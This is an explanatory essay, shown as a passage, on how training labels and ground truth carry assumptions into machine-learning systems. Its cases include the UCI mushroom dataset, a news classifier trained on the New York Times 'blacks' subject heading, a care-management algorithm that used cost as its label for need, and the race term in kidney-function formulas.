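# Training labels and ground truth in AI: the assumptions they carry and the authority they give

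## What labels, rewards and ground truth are

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers build a system from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In the most common form, supervised learning, every example has a label, which is the answer the system should give, such as "cat" for a photograph, "pneumonia" for an X-ray, or a subject heading for a newspaper article. People chose those labels at a particular time and for a particular purpose, and much of what they took for granted passes into the system. The same people, or others following the same instructions, usually also label the examples used to test the system, so their assumptions affect both its training and its evaluation.

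### Learning from labels

Training adjusts the parameters of a function, which are numbers that determine its output. The function takes an input x (such as the pixels of an X-ray) and returns an output f(x). A formula called the loss compares f(x) with the label y and gives a large value when they are far apart. The training program shifts the many parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the average loss over the examples, and repeats this step, often millions of times. The loss compares the output with y, not with the actual condition of the patient's lungs.

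With unlimited data, an idealised system trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the label will output the average label among similar inputs. If it is trained with the logarithmic loss that engineers use for categories, it will output each label's share among those inputs. For example, if radiologists wrote "pneumonia" on 70% of the X-rays that look a certain way, the system would output 0.7 for the next one. This is the probability that a radiologist would write "pneumonia". It reflects the probability that the patient has pneumonia only to the extent that what radiologists write tracks the disease.

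The test has the same limit, because it measures accuracy as the rate of agreement with more labels of the same kind. *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) describes the routine, drawing on two years inside an image-processing laboratory. Researchers collect data, label it by hand and store both in a database. They then design the algorithm on one part of the database and evaluate it on the rest.

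The target is what a label is meant to represent, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Engineers often use "target" for the label itself, which hides the difference between the two. When the target is hard to record, people record a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for it. For example, a website that wants to promote articles its readers find worthwhile might count clicks.

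In reinforcement learning, a system learns from scores instead of correct answers. It produces an output and receives a number, the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For a chess program, the number can come straight from the rules of the game. For chatbots, it often comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train on people's comparisons of answers. Either way, the system learns to get a high score, as a supervised system learns to predict the label. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word of existing documents, so the next word serves as the label and no annotator is needed. Jaton pointed out in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, that most commercial generative systems combine this self-supervised learning with supervised parts, which still use answers people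 supply.

Ground truth is the set of labels or reference answers that developers treat as correct when they train or score a system.

### Where the term comes from

"Ground truth" once had a nearly literal meaning. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traced it to military reconnaissance. Documents from early 1964 in the CIA's archive use it for the actual conditions beneath an aircraft carrying sensors. In one of them, it covered hourly weather reports from the day before the flight, photographs of the target, airport logs and an analysis of every exposed material in the area. Civilian remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites, was using the term by 1965. By 2021, Woodhouse counted about 6,088 remote-sensing articles that used it in their title, abstract or keywords, compared with 22,302 in computer science and engineering.

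Tollmann (2024) observed in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture* that the ground became a metaphor in machine learning. At the same time, the people providing ground truth often lost access to information that the system lacked. An observer on the ground could check facts the camera could not capture, for instance by digging up the soil, but an annotator who labels a photograph has only the photograph, as the system does. Remote sensing has moved in the same direction. Foody (2024) noted in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* that ground data now often come from experts reading sharper images of the same place.

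Woodhouse regards "ground truth" as a colloquialism for what measurement standards call the accepted reference value. The same standards divide accuracy into precision and trueness. Precision concerns the random scatter between repeated measurements, and trueness concerns bias, the distance between their average and the true value. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high is precise but not true, and weighing the flour repeatedly will not remove the error.

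### Slips, biases and assumptions

Labels can go wrong in three ways. Random errors have no pattern, such as when a tired annotator hits the wrong key. Systematic errors recur in the same kind of case. For example, if a field guide misidentifies a species, everyone who uses the guide repeats the mistake. Encoded assumptions are built into the list of permitted answers or the rule about what counts as evidence, so labels can be wrong even if no annotator makes a mistake.

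*Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), which argues that every ground truth is a human construction, gives a clear example from Mars. Researchers cataloguing fresh impact craters counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image of the spot without it and a later image with it. Even if every label followed that rule perfectly, some recent craters would be labelled "not fresh" because no camera had photographed the spot beforehand.

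The choice of categories can matter as much as the evidence. Another team sorted Martian terrain into 14 types, and its classifier reached 74% accuracy. When the team sorted the same pixels into 5 coarser types, a new classifier reached 92%. Each figure applies only to its own set of categories, so someone choosing a landing site would first have to decide which distinctions the rover needs.

### A thousand cases

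Suppose a test has 1,000 cases with yes-or-no answers, and its labels follow an accepted convention that gives the wrong answer for 100 of them, all in one recognisable kind of case. A model that has learned the convention, errors included, matches every label and scores 100%, though only 900 of its answers are correct. A model that answers every case correctly differs from the labels on those 100 cases and scores 90%, so anyone who chooses by score picks the worse model.

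Now keep the number of wrong labels at 100 but scatter them at random.

| Model | Right about the world | Score if the 100 errors follow the convention | Average score if the 100 errors fall at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the convention | 90% | 100% | 82% |
| Always right | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The 82% comes from 810 cases in which the model and the label are both right, plus 10 in which both are wrong and therefore match, because there are only two possible answers. More generally, a model that is right in a share a of cases scores on average 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a, which rises with a. Random errors therefore lower the scores of good models but on average still leave the better model ahead, whereas the convention put it behind.

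Random labelling mistakes also do less harm in training than a faulty labelling convention does. Among the training examples that resemble a given case, about nine in ten still carry the right label, so a system that learns the most common answer will be right. A large network can memorise the wrong labels too, but a memorised mistake has no bearing on the next case. When the convention is at fault, the most common answer is itself wrong, and a better learner reproduces it more faithfully.

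Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't reveal this problem. With 100,000 cases, the convention gets 10,000 wrong, the copying model still scores 100% and the correct model still scores 90%. The standard error on that 90% shrinks from about 1 percentage point to 0.1, but the score still measures agreement with the labels rather than correctness. Adding annotators doesn't help either if they all learned the same convention. A majority vote of three people who each err independently in 10% of cases is wrong in only 2.8%, but three people who share the convention vote unanimously, and the original 100 cases stay wrong. Engineers commonly look for errors by inspecting the cases where model and label disagree, but the copying model has no such cases.

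Foody simulated the effect with realistic numbers based on maps of surface water. The classifier detected 85% of the water, and the ground data missed just under 4%. When their errors tended to fall on the same cases, the measured detection rate was nearly 89%. When the errors were independent, all four of Foody's accuracy measures were too low. Foody expects shared errors wherever the classifier and the ground data come from a similar process, and warns that agreement among experts is an imperfect guide because experts can agree on a wrong answer.

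The remedy is an independent check, using evidence about the target that the labelling process did not produce, such as a laboratory test, a later outcome or a site visit. A small sample can be enough. If the copying model is wrong in one case in ten, checking 50 random cases by a sound method will reveal about five errors, and the chance of finding none is roughly 0.5%. The check may have faults of its own, as long as it doesn't share those of the labelling process.

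### The mushroom dataset

An independent check can test the answer to a known question, but if an assumption encoded in the labels has changed the question, someone must first notice that a choice was made. Teachers still demonstrate classification with the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* dataset (1987), which describes 8,124 hypothetical mushrooms of 23 species by 22 features such as odour, cap shape and gill colour. The descriptions come from a 1981 field guide by the Audubon Society, an American conservation group. Each species was identified as definitely edible, definitely poisonous, or of unknown edibility and not recommended. The dataset combines the last group with the poisonous one, so its only labels are edible and poisonous.

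The merger is sensible for foragers, who should leave unknown mushrooms alone. But it changed the meaning of "poisonous" from "contains poison" to "not known to be safe". Even without data-entry errors, the label is therefore false as a statement about toxins for any harmless species in that group.

Later users can learn from a sentence in the documentation that some of the 3,916 "poisonous" entries were originally unknown, but they cannot undo the change because no column marks which ones. Wagner, Heider and Hattab (2021) report in *Mushroom data creation, curation, and simulation to support classification tasks* that neither the intermediate data nor the method for generating the hypothetical entries was published.

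Readers can't tell this from the scores either. The dataset's documentation file, *Mushroom Database* (1987), includes four short rules, contributed later by the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch, that together classify every entry correctly. The first rule, which calls a mushroom poisonous if it has a smell other than almond or anise, is 98.52% accurate on its own. The same file repeats the field guide's warning that no simple rule for edibility exists. The rules can match the merged label perfectly for 23 species without contradicting that warning, but a reader who saw only the 100% score would not guess that the warning applies.

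Ortiz-Letechipia, Galvan-Tejada and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Classification and selection of the main features for the identification of toxicity* that the database's year of publication does not affect results, because the features are timeless. They also described the merger of "unknown" with "poisonous" as made for their own study. Cap shapes may be timeless, but a verdict of "unknown" from 1981 can go out of date. Their best model made no mistakes on the test cases, and they suggested that such models could help to prevent poisoning. Wagner and colleagues set out to replace the old data with 61,069 hypothetical mushrooms from 173 species, but the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Secondary Mushroom Dataset* again merges the unknown with the poisonous.

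### Jaton's thesis

Jaton holds that choices of this sort come before the algorithm and largely determine it, hence the slogan "we get the algorithms of our ground truths". The main example is saliency detection, the task of finding what first catches the eye in a picture. In 1998 the developers of an early program conceded that they could hardly evaluate it objectively on ordinary photographs, because observers may disagree about what stands out. In 2007 Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the task to finding the single most salient object.

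From 130,099 images, the researchers picked 20,840 that seemed to contain just one eye-catching object. Three people drew a rectangle around the object, and the team kept the roughly 13,000 images on which the rectangles shared at least 80% of their pixels. Nine more people then labelled 5,000 of those. These labels served as the right answer against which programs could be scored. But the training and test sets both excluded pictures with several eye-catching objects and pictures on which the annotators disagreed, so the scores could not measure a program's failure on them.

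On what Jaton calls the axiomatic view, the problem is given and an algorithm is a way of solving it as well as possible. On the problem-oriented view, an algorithm retrieves outputs that people designed beforehand. Jaton wants to keep both views. The thesis is strongest as an account of what counts as success, which the saliency team plainly created. It explains less about how well a program will perform, since algorithms of very different quality compete on the same ground truth. Jaton also qualifies the thesis with "to a certain extent".

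### Four ways of making a ground truth

Högberg and colleagues extend the argument to machine learning at large and sort ground truths by how people make them. Even direct measurement, which looks the least subjective, requires someone to choose the instrument, where to put it and when to record. Experts can interpret the data, as when neurologists spend hours painting regions onto images of brain slices. A crowd can label by consensus, as with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries confirmed whether a given thing appeared in an image, on the assumption that they would all understand the concepts alike. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, add that such workers apply definitions from experts and developers and can seldom question them. The remaining way is to manufacture the data, as when researchers insert artificial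 nodules into real lung scans. The correct answer is then certain, but the artificial nodules may not look like real ones.

From this they draw the idea of situated reliability, which means that a model is reliable in a given context rather than in general. In one of their examples, undocumented processing had made public MRI scans artificially easy to work with, and a model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected data. They ask dataset makers to state the conditions of proper use, and researchers to build several ground truths for one problem and compare the results. The comparison is a good idea, but as the thousand cases show, it helps only if the versions differ in the assumption that is wrong.

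The paper answers four objections. The first is that these datasets are simply the best representations of natural facts, to which the paper replies that other steps would have produced another dataset. The second treats the expert as an oracle who is always right, or as a sensor who merely records. In response, the paper cites findings that medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. The third is that more data, or more kinds of data, would solve the problem. The paper accepts that this might improve performance across contexts but says it would not remove the choices involved in making a dataset. The fourth is that all this documentation is too much work, and the paper agrees that it is work but says it is necessary.

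The reply about experts is based on evidence and is hard to reject. The reply about natural facts proves less than it seems to, because a dataset that could have come out differently may still be the best one available.

### Whether "constructed" means "not true"

Ground truths can be contingent without being subjective. The paper's title sets a human construction against an objective truth, and the paper at one point calls the process of making ground truths "contingent, and therefore subjective". But people could have built a different scale from Celsius, and it would still be true that water at sea level boils at about 100 degrees Celsius. Similarly, people choose which question a label answers, but for most questions the facts then determine whether the answer is right. "Not fresh" is true of a Martian crater if it means that no before-and-after pair of images exists, and may be false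 if it means that the crater is old. Högberg and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they ask whether merging the mushroom classes introduced errors, since that question assumes that labels can be correct or incorrect.

Some targets, such as what stands out in a photograph or whether a remark sounds rude, depend on how people respond, so disagreement among annotators may be information about the target itself. Smart and colleagues write that ground truth in computer science does not exist independently of the minds of developers and annotators. That is fair for what stands out in a photograph, and true of any dataset as something people made, but whether a mushroom is toxic does not depend on what annotators think.

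A source has epistemic authority in a field when a person has good reason to believe something in that field because the source says it. A test score can give a system this authority only if there is reason, independent of the labels, to think that the labels follow the target.

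## A newspaper's old subject label in a present-day classifier

For twenty years, indexers at *The New York Times* filed articles under the subject heading "blacks". Long afterwards, a classifier trained on their work still attached that heading to new stories from other outlets. In *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025) found that the label worked partly as a detector of talk about racism, even when the victims were not Black, and that it could miss a story about Black Americans written in newer terms.

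### The indexers and their purpose

The training data came from the New York Times Annotated Corpus, about 1.8 million articles published between January 1987 and June 2007. Sandhaus (2009), in *New York Times Article on NYT Annotated Corpus*, reported that The New York Times Index had tagged more than 1.5 million of them by hand, using a fixed list of permitted terms called a controlled vocabulary. Washington University Libraries describe the taggers as library scientists and add that software tagged over 275,000 articles, which the website's production staff then checked.

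An index helps people find articles, so indexers can leave a lot out. The newspaper's current rule, which Parrucci explains in *Tagging tool at The New York Times*, is to tag the focus of an article and not everything it mentions. Earlier indexers also used few tags: *Learning Representations of Social Media Users* (2018) counted an average of 2.1 descriptor tags per article in 1998, ignoring the rarest tags. An article could therefore discuss Black Americans without carrying the tag. That does little harm in an index, but a classifier normally treats a missing tag as a "no" and learns from it.

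### From index to classifier

Bhargava and colleagues came across the heading while using the classifier in their research. Several of them work on Media Cloud, an open archive of online news. Roberts, Bhargava and colleagues (2021) describe in *Media Cloud* how the archive added topics to every English story it collected, using a model built on Times topics. They credit the model to an MIT master's thesis, *News Matter* (Rubinovitz, 2017).

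The classifier converts words to numbers with word2vec, a method that gives similar lists of numbers to words used in similar contexts. Google made these lists from news text. The classifier uses them to calculate a probability for each of the 600 most frequent Times labels, and an article can receive several labels at once. The research tool displayed a label if its probability was above 0.2.

No test score raised the alarm. The researchers saw "blacks" on the screen, and it struck them as antiquated and "othering".

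In the corpus, "blacks" was the 52nd most common label, on 22,332 articles or 1.2% of the total, and a separate label, "blacks (in US)", appeared on 9,317. The presence of the word "blacks" in the text correlated with the label at 0.82, and both became rarer over the two decades. Of the articles labeled "blacks", 17.34% were also labeled "discrimination" and 8.85% "racial relations".

### How a word-level explanation works

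To find out which words the classifier relied on, the team used LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME explains one prediction at a time, without access to the classifier's internals. It makes many copies of an article, deletes random words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's score by adding up a weight for each word still present.

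If f(z) is the classifier's score for copy z and g(z) is the formula's estimate, LIME chooses the weights that minimise the sum, over all copies, of

π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The factor π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. A cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short enough to read.

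Suppose a classifier gives a text 0.6 if it contains at least one of the words "racism" and "racial", and 0 otherwise. If a text contains both, deleting only one doesn't change the score. But LIME also tries copies with both words deleted, and if all four combinations counted equally, it would give each word a weight of 0.3. This explanation is useful because both words do matter, but it is slightly wrong, since LIME's formula predicts 0.75 for the full text instead of 0.6. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limitation, which arises because LIME assumes that the effects of words add up. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also identifies several sources of uncertainty in the method itself.

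Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers whose important words were already known, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME can find what a model depends on.

### The words behind the label

The team assembled four sets of articles: 5,000 from the corpus with the label, 5,000 from the corpus without it, 437 published by Black US media in April 2023, and 8,163 from national US outlets that month. They took twenty articles that scored above 0.2 from each set, ran LIME with 1,000 altered copies of each article, and averaged the weights.

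The words "racial", "racism", "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women" raised the score. Terms for Asian Americans, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people did not appear among the influential words, but the researchers note that this may be due to chance, since each set had only twenty articles.

The researchers had expected the Black outlets to score second only to the articles that Times indexers had labelled. Instead, among stories above the threshold, those from Black outlets had the lowest scores. They suspect a mismatch between the training text and the way these outlets write. One possible reason is that a newspaper with mostly Black readers seldom needs to say that the people in a story are Black. If so, the label identifies stories that treat race as a topic rather than stories about Black people.

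A close reading of the 25 highest-scoring articles in each set supports the same conclusion. The top labelled Times articles and the top national stories of 2023 were mostly about police, juries and lawsuits. The Black outlets' top stories covered a wider range of subjects, with less about policing and more about individuals.

### Tests on later news

The researchers also hand-picked eight recent articles on which they suspected the classifier would fail, and they report scores for six. The last column below shows the result a stricter threshold would have given.

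| Story | Score for "blacks" | Label shown at 0.2 | Label shown at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, anti-Asian discrimination during COVID-19 | 0.04 | No | No |
| Fox News, anti-Asian discrimination during COVID-19 | 0.35 | Yes | No |
| Three stories on Black Lives Matter | 0.65 to 0.77 | Yes | Yes |
| Fox News, Black Lives Matter fundraising | 0.02 | No | No |

The Fox News story about anti-Asian discrimination got the label mainly because it contained the word "racism". The classifier labeled the CNN story on the same subject as health coverage. So the label doesn't reliably detect stories about racism either, and the nickname "racism detector" is fair only in the sense that the label responds to words such as "racism". The classifier also had no better label available, because the Times had used Asian-related headings too rarely for them to be among the 600 that the model could assign.

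In the three Black Lives Matter stories that received the label, the word "Black" was the strongest clue. The fundraising story mostly used the abbreviation "BLM" and scored close to zero. In American newspapers before 2007, those letters probably meant the Bureau of Land Management, if they appeared at all. Savage (2025), in *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*, writes as if the classifier missed several such stories, but the study reports only one.

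Six hand-picked stories can prove that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. The anti-Asian example also depends on the threshold. A score of 0.35 is nearly thirty times the label's share of the corpus, but the label was still more likely wrong than right by the classifier's estimate. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would have removed this error, but perhaps many correct labels too.

Bhargava and colleagues conclude that the label embeds out-of-date racial attitudes, but their tests support a narrower claim. If most Times articles that mentioned racism between 1987 and 2007 concerned Black Americans, a classifier would learn to associate the two from accurate indexing, whatever the indexers' attitudes were. A high score is then reasonable evidence that a Times indexer of that period would have used the heading, but much weaker evidence of what a 2023 story is about.

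### What the explanation showed and what readers supplied

LIME showed that the word "racism" raised the score. The researchers themselves judged that it shouldn't, at least for a story about Asian Americans, based on their own idea of what the label should mean.

LIME contributes even less to the objection to the name. Inside the classifier, "blacks" is one of 600 output positions. If someone renamed it "topic 52", LIME would return the same words and weights. Readers recognise the name as dated because they know current usage. In its style guide, the National Association of Black Journalists (NABJ) asks writers to use "Black" as an adjective and to prefer "Black people" to "Blacks". In 2020, thirteen years after the corpus ends, the Associated Press began to capitalise the word, a change Daniszewski announced in *The decision to capitalize Black*.

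A person always has to do this step when an explanation only lists words. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on the word "Posting" from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were about atheism, and it predicted the test labels very well. People rejected it because they knew that a message header has nothing to do with religion. An independent check on ordinary web pages confirmed their judgment. The classifier scored only 57.3% on those pages, while a version trained without many of the suspect words scored 69.0%, despite doing worse on the original test.

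In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations of the predictions, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible clue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 still trusted it. All the students saw the same highlighted patches of snow, but each still had to decide whether relying on snow was acceptable.

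Software can make part of this decision if someone writes down the standard first. *NLPGuard* (2024) has separate components that find the words a classifier relies on, decide which of them are protected attributes, such as race or gender, and alter the training data. Applied to the Times label, such a system might flag "Black" and "Hispanic", although "Black" is legitimate evidence that a story concerns Black people. It might also miss "racism", which caused the error but names no group. *Label Forensics* (2025) instead reconstructs a label's meaning by finding varied sentences that a classifier consistently assigns to it, with average consistency of about 92%. An auditor could use this method to learn what "blacks" means in the classifier, but would still have to decide what it should mean.

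### The same tool in 1990

Suppose an editor at the Times in 1990 had had LIME, which did not yet exist, and a classifier trained on the paper's recent articles. The editor could have found that the classifier depended on the word "racism", provided the word was already as influential. To recognise this as a fault, the editor would also have had to try a story about discrimination against Asian Americans. "Blacks" was the wrong heading for such a story even by the standards of 1990, so anyone who thought to look could have found the error.

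It would have been much harder to notice that the name "blacks" was dated, because the word was ordinary in the paper's own articles. According to a Times editorial that Price quoted in *A Fight Over "Aliens"* (2016), the Library of Congress had retired the heading "Negro" in 1975, so many readers probably saw "blacks" as the modern term. Usage was already changing, though. According to Tignor's *african americans blacks etc* (2017), the library replaced "Afro-Americans" with "African Americans" in 2000. Some critics might have objected to the name in 1990, but an explanation listing "racial" and "racism" would have given them no new argument.

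In 1990 Carolyn Martindale published a study of how four major newspapers had covered Black Americans since 1950. Bhargava and colleagues cite it for the finding that coverage dwelt on crime, victimhood and poverty. Someone who knew that study could have seen the label's association with police and courts as a problem at the time, but could not have discovered the failure on "BLM", because the movement did not yet exist.

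### Renaming, removing and relabelling

Emory Libraries' *Cataloging for change* describes how a group of librarians got the equivalent library heading changed from "Blacks" to "Black people", after which software updated the existing records. Renaming works well in a catalogue, where a person has judged what each book is about and only the name is wrong. In the classifier, it would change only the text on the screen. The Fox News story about anti-Asian discrimination would still score 0.35, now under "Black people". Renaming could also make the fault harder to find, since the old name prompted the audit.

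Deleting the label prevents that mistake, but it leaves "blacks (in US)", "discrimination" and the other headings that the same indexers assigned to the same articles. It also deprives researchers of a way, however poor, to find coverage of Black Americans. Media Cloud eventually dropped all its subject labels. Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) report in *Media Cloud 2.0* that the team switched off the old system in December 2023 and that the new one stores no themes. They say that so much metadata was hard to maintain. Other tools also use models trained on the same corpus and its tags, including *MIT News Classify*, which the Tegmark Group at MIT built in 2020.

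A developer could instead delete the misleading words and retrain. Ribeiro and colleagues had people with no machine-learning expertise do this for the religion classifier, and about eleven minutes of work per classifier considerably improved its performance on the web pages. But "Posting" was irrelevant to religion, whereas "racism" often does indicate that a Times article concerned Black Americans. Without it, the classifier would probably rely more on "racial" and "minorities", which can cause the same error.

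Relabelling changes what the classifier learns, so it can do more than the other remedies. Bhargava and colleagues describe a 2013 attempt by Elena Mozzherina, who grouped similar articles and reassigned the corpus's labels to make them less redundant and more consistent. More consistent labels would not help if the heading were consistently wrong for a certain kind of story. People could reread the articles under a current definition, or a language model could do it faster, though either would bring its own assumptions. The articles would still end in 2007, and a classifier cannot learn a sense of "BLM" that never appears in its training text, so the developers would also need recent stories. Anyone starting now would need an existing copy of the corpus, because the distributor lists Sandhaus's *The New York Times Annotated Corpus* (2008) as no longer available.

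In *Automated Text Classification of News Articles* (2021), Barberá, Boydstun and colleagues recommend keyword searches rather than an archive's ready-made subject categories for researchers who only want to collect articles on a subject. A keyword list can be as dated as a label, but researchers can see its assumptions and add a missing term such as "BLM".

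## Medical labels: care costs, kidney function and X-ray grades

The researchers who studied the Times label had to rely on reading, because no laboratory test can settle what a newspaper story is about. In medicine, researchers can often get a second measurement of the same patient. In the cases below, researchers and doctors compared such a measurement with a label that a health system already trusted.

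### Cost of care as a label for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so software helps choose the candidates. Health systems and insurers applied such software to about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates in 2019.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had rare access to the inputs, scores and training label of one widely used tool. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the next year, and the hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates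 for the programme. The hospital asked patients' own doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Anyone who tested the tool against its own label, cost, would have found almost no racial bias.

The researchers then compared the scores with the diagnoses and laboratory results in the hospital's records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

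Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. They cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific illnesses. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same cost, and so the same score. Forecasting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the costs themselves differed.

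All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors also contributed. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The pattern of spending in their own data also differed, with Black patients having lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This would make sense if they were often treated late.

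To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill in both groups. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Changing the label

The researchers next trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. They tested each model on patients left out of training and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

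| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each label is a defensible measure of "need", and the models differ by only a few percentage points in the costs and illnesses they capture, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this kind of problem label bias, where developers train a model on a biased proxy instead of the ideal target.

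Doctors corrected little of the score's racial bias, although they saw more of each patient's record than the score used. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the finding as limited to one algorithm at one medical centre. It does concern only one algorithm, but the manufacturer also found the disparity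 in its national data.

The replacement label counts a chronic condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so it probably misses more illness among people who see doctors less often. If so, the true gap was larger than the study found. The count also does not show who would gain most from extra care. Health systems assume that the sickest patients will, and Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this as an assumption.

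A later paper, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, revisits the care-management case and warns against giving a model every available input when its label is a proxy. An input can do harm if it predicts a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the target, or the reverse. Distance from a clinic might be an example, because people who live far away may spend less on care even though their health is, if anything, worse. A model trained on cost would use distance to lower their scores.

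*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a tool called AEquity and tests it on the same choice of labels. With data on 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, AEquity could identify the label that minimised the bias. This kind of audit needs little data, but it can only compare labels that somebody has already recorded.

A more philosophical article, *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argues that cost would have passed conventional tests of validity as a label, and that the real objection to it is ethical, because cost is not an adequate stand-in for need where access to care is unequal. Cost would indeed have passed tests that compared the scores with spending. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by ordinary means, comparing the scores with diagnoses and blood tests. The ethical argument is more useful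 for deciding which comparisons to make.

### Kidney disease and the threshold of 60

A diagnosis can depend on a formula that contains a debatable assumption. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. To measure it directly, they give the patient a substance such as iohexol and track how fast the body clears it. This takes hours, so laboratories usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. A rate that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, even if the patient has no other sign of damage.

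For years, the usual formula in the United States was one that a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration published in 2009. As *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies* recounts, the group derived it from 8,254 people in ten studies that had measured GFR directly. For a man whose creatinine level C is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the estimate is

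141 × (C/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, multiplied by 1.159 if he is Black.

The group included the last factor because earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR, according to *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*. In 2021, Inker and colleagues, in *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race*, fitted new equations without race, using ten studies with 8,254 participants, 31.5% of them Black. The version for creatinine gives the same man an estimate of

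142 × (C/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

The table applies both formulas to a 60-year-old man at two levels of creatinine.

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2009 formula, recorded as Black | 2009 formula, not recorded as Black | 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 63 | 54 | 58 |
| 1.3 | 69 | 59 | 63 |

When his laboratory switches from the 2009 formula to the 2021 formula, the man's diagnosis can change even if his blood and kidneys don't. If he is Black and his creatinine stays at 1.4, his result moves from above the threshold to below it, and he gains a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease. If he is not Black and his creatinine stays at 1.3, his result moves from below the threshold to above it, and he loses the diagnosis.

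Any label derived from the estimate changes too. A hospital that trained a model to recognise kidney disease using records from before and after the switch would give it conflicting answers for identical blood tests. A researcher who counted cases by year could mistake the effect of the switch for a real rise in disease. Inker and colleagues calculated that their creatinine equation would raise the estimated prevalence of chronic kidney disease among Black Americans, while the figure for everyone else would stay similar or fall.

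### Arguments over the race term

Inker and colleagues begin with the objection that race is a social rather than a biological category. The old formula gave the same 16% increase to everyone recorded as Black, whatever their build, diet or ancestry. In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology formed a task force on the question. It worked for ten months and weighed accuracy against other considerations, including the consequences for patients' care. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force recommended that every US laboratory adopt the 2021 creatinine equation immediately.

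The main objection concerns accuracy. Black and non-Black participants in these studies differ in average GFR at the same creatinine level, so a formula that doesn't distinguish them gives an estimate between the two averages. Inker and colleagues tested the 2009 and 2021 equations on a further 4,050 people with directly measured GFR. For Black participants, the median error stayed about the same size but changed direction, from an overestimate of 3.7 units with the 2009 equation to an underestimate of 3.6 with the 2021 equation. For the other participants, the median overestimate grew from 0.5 to 3.9 units.

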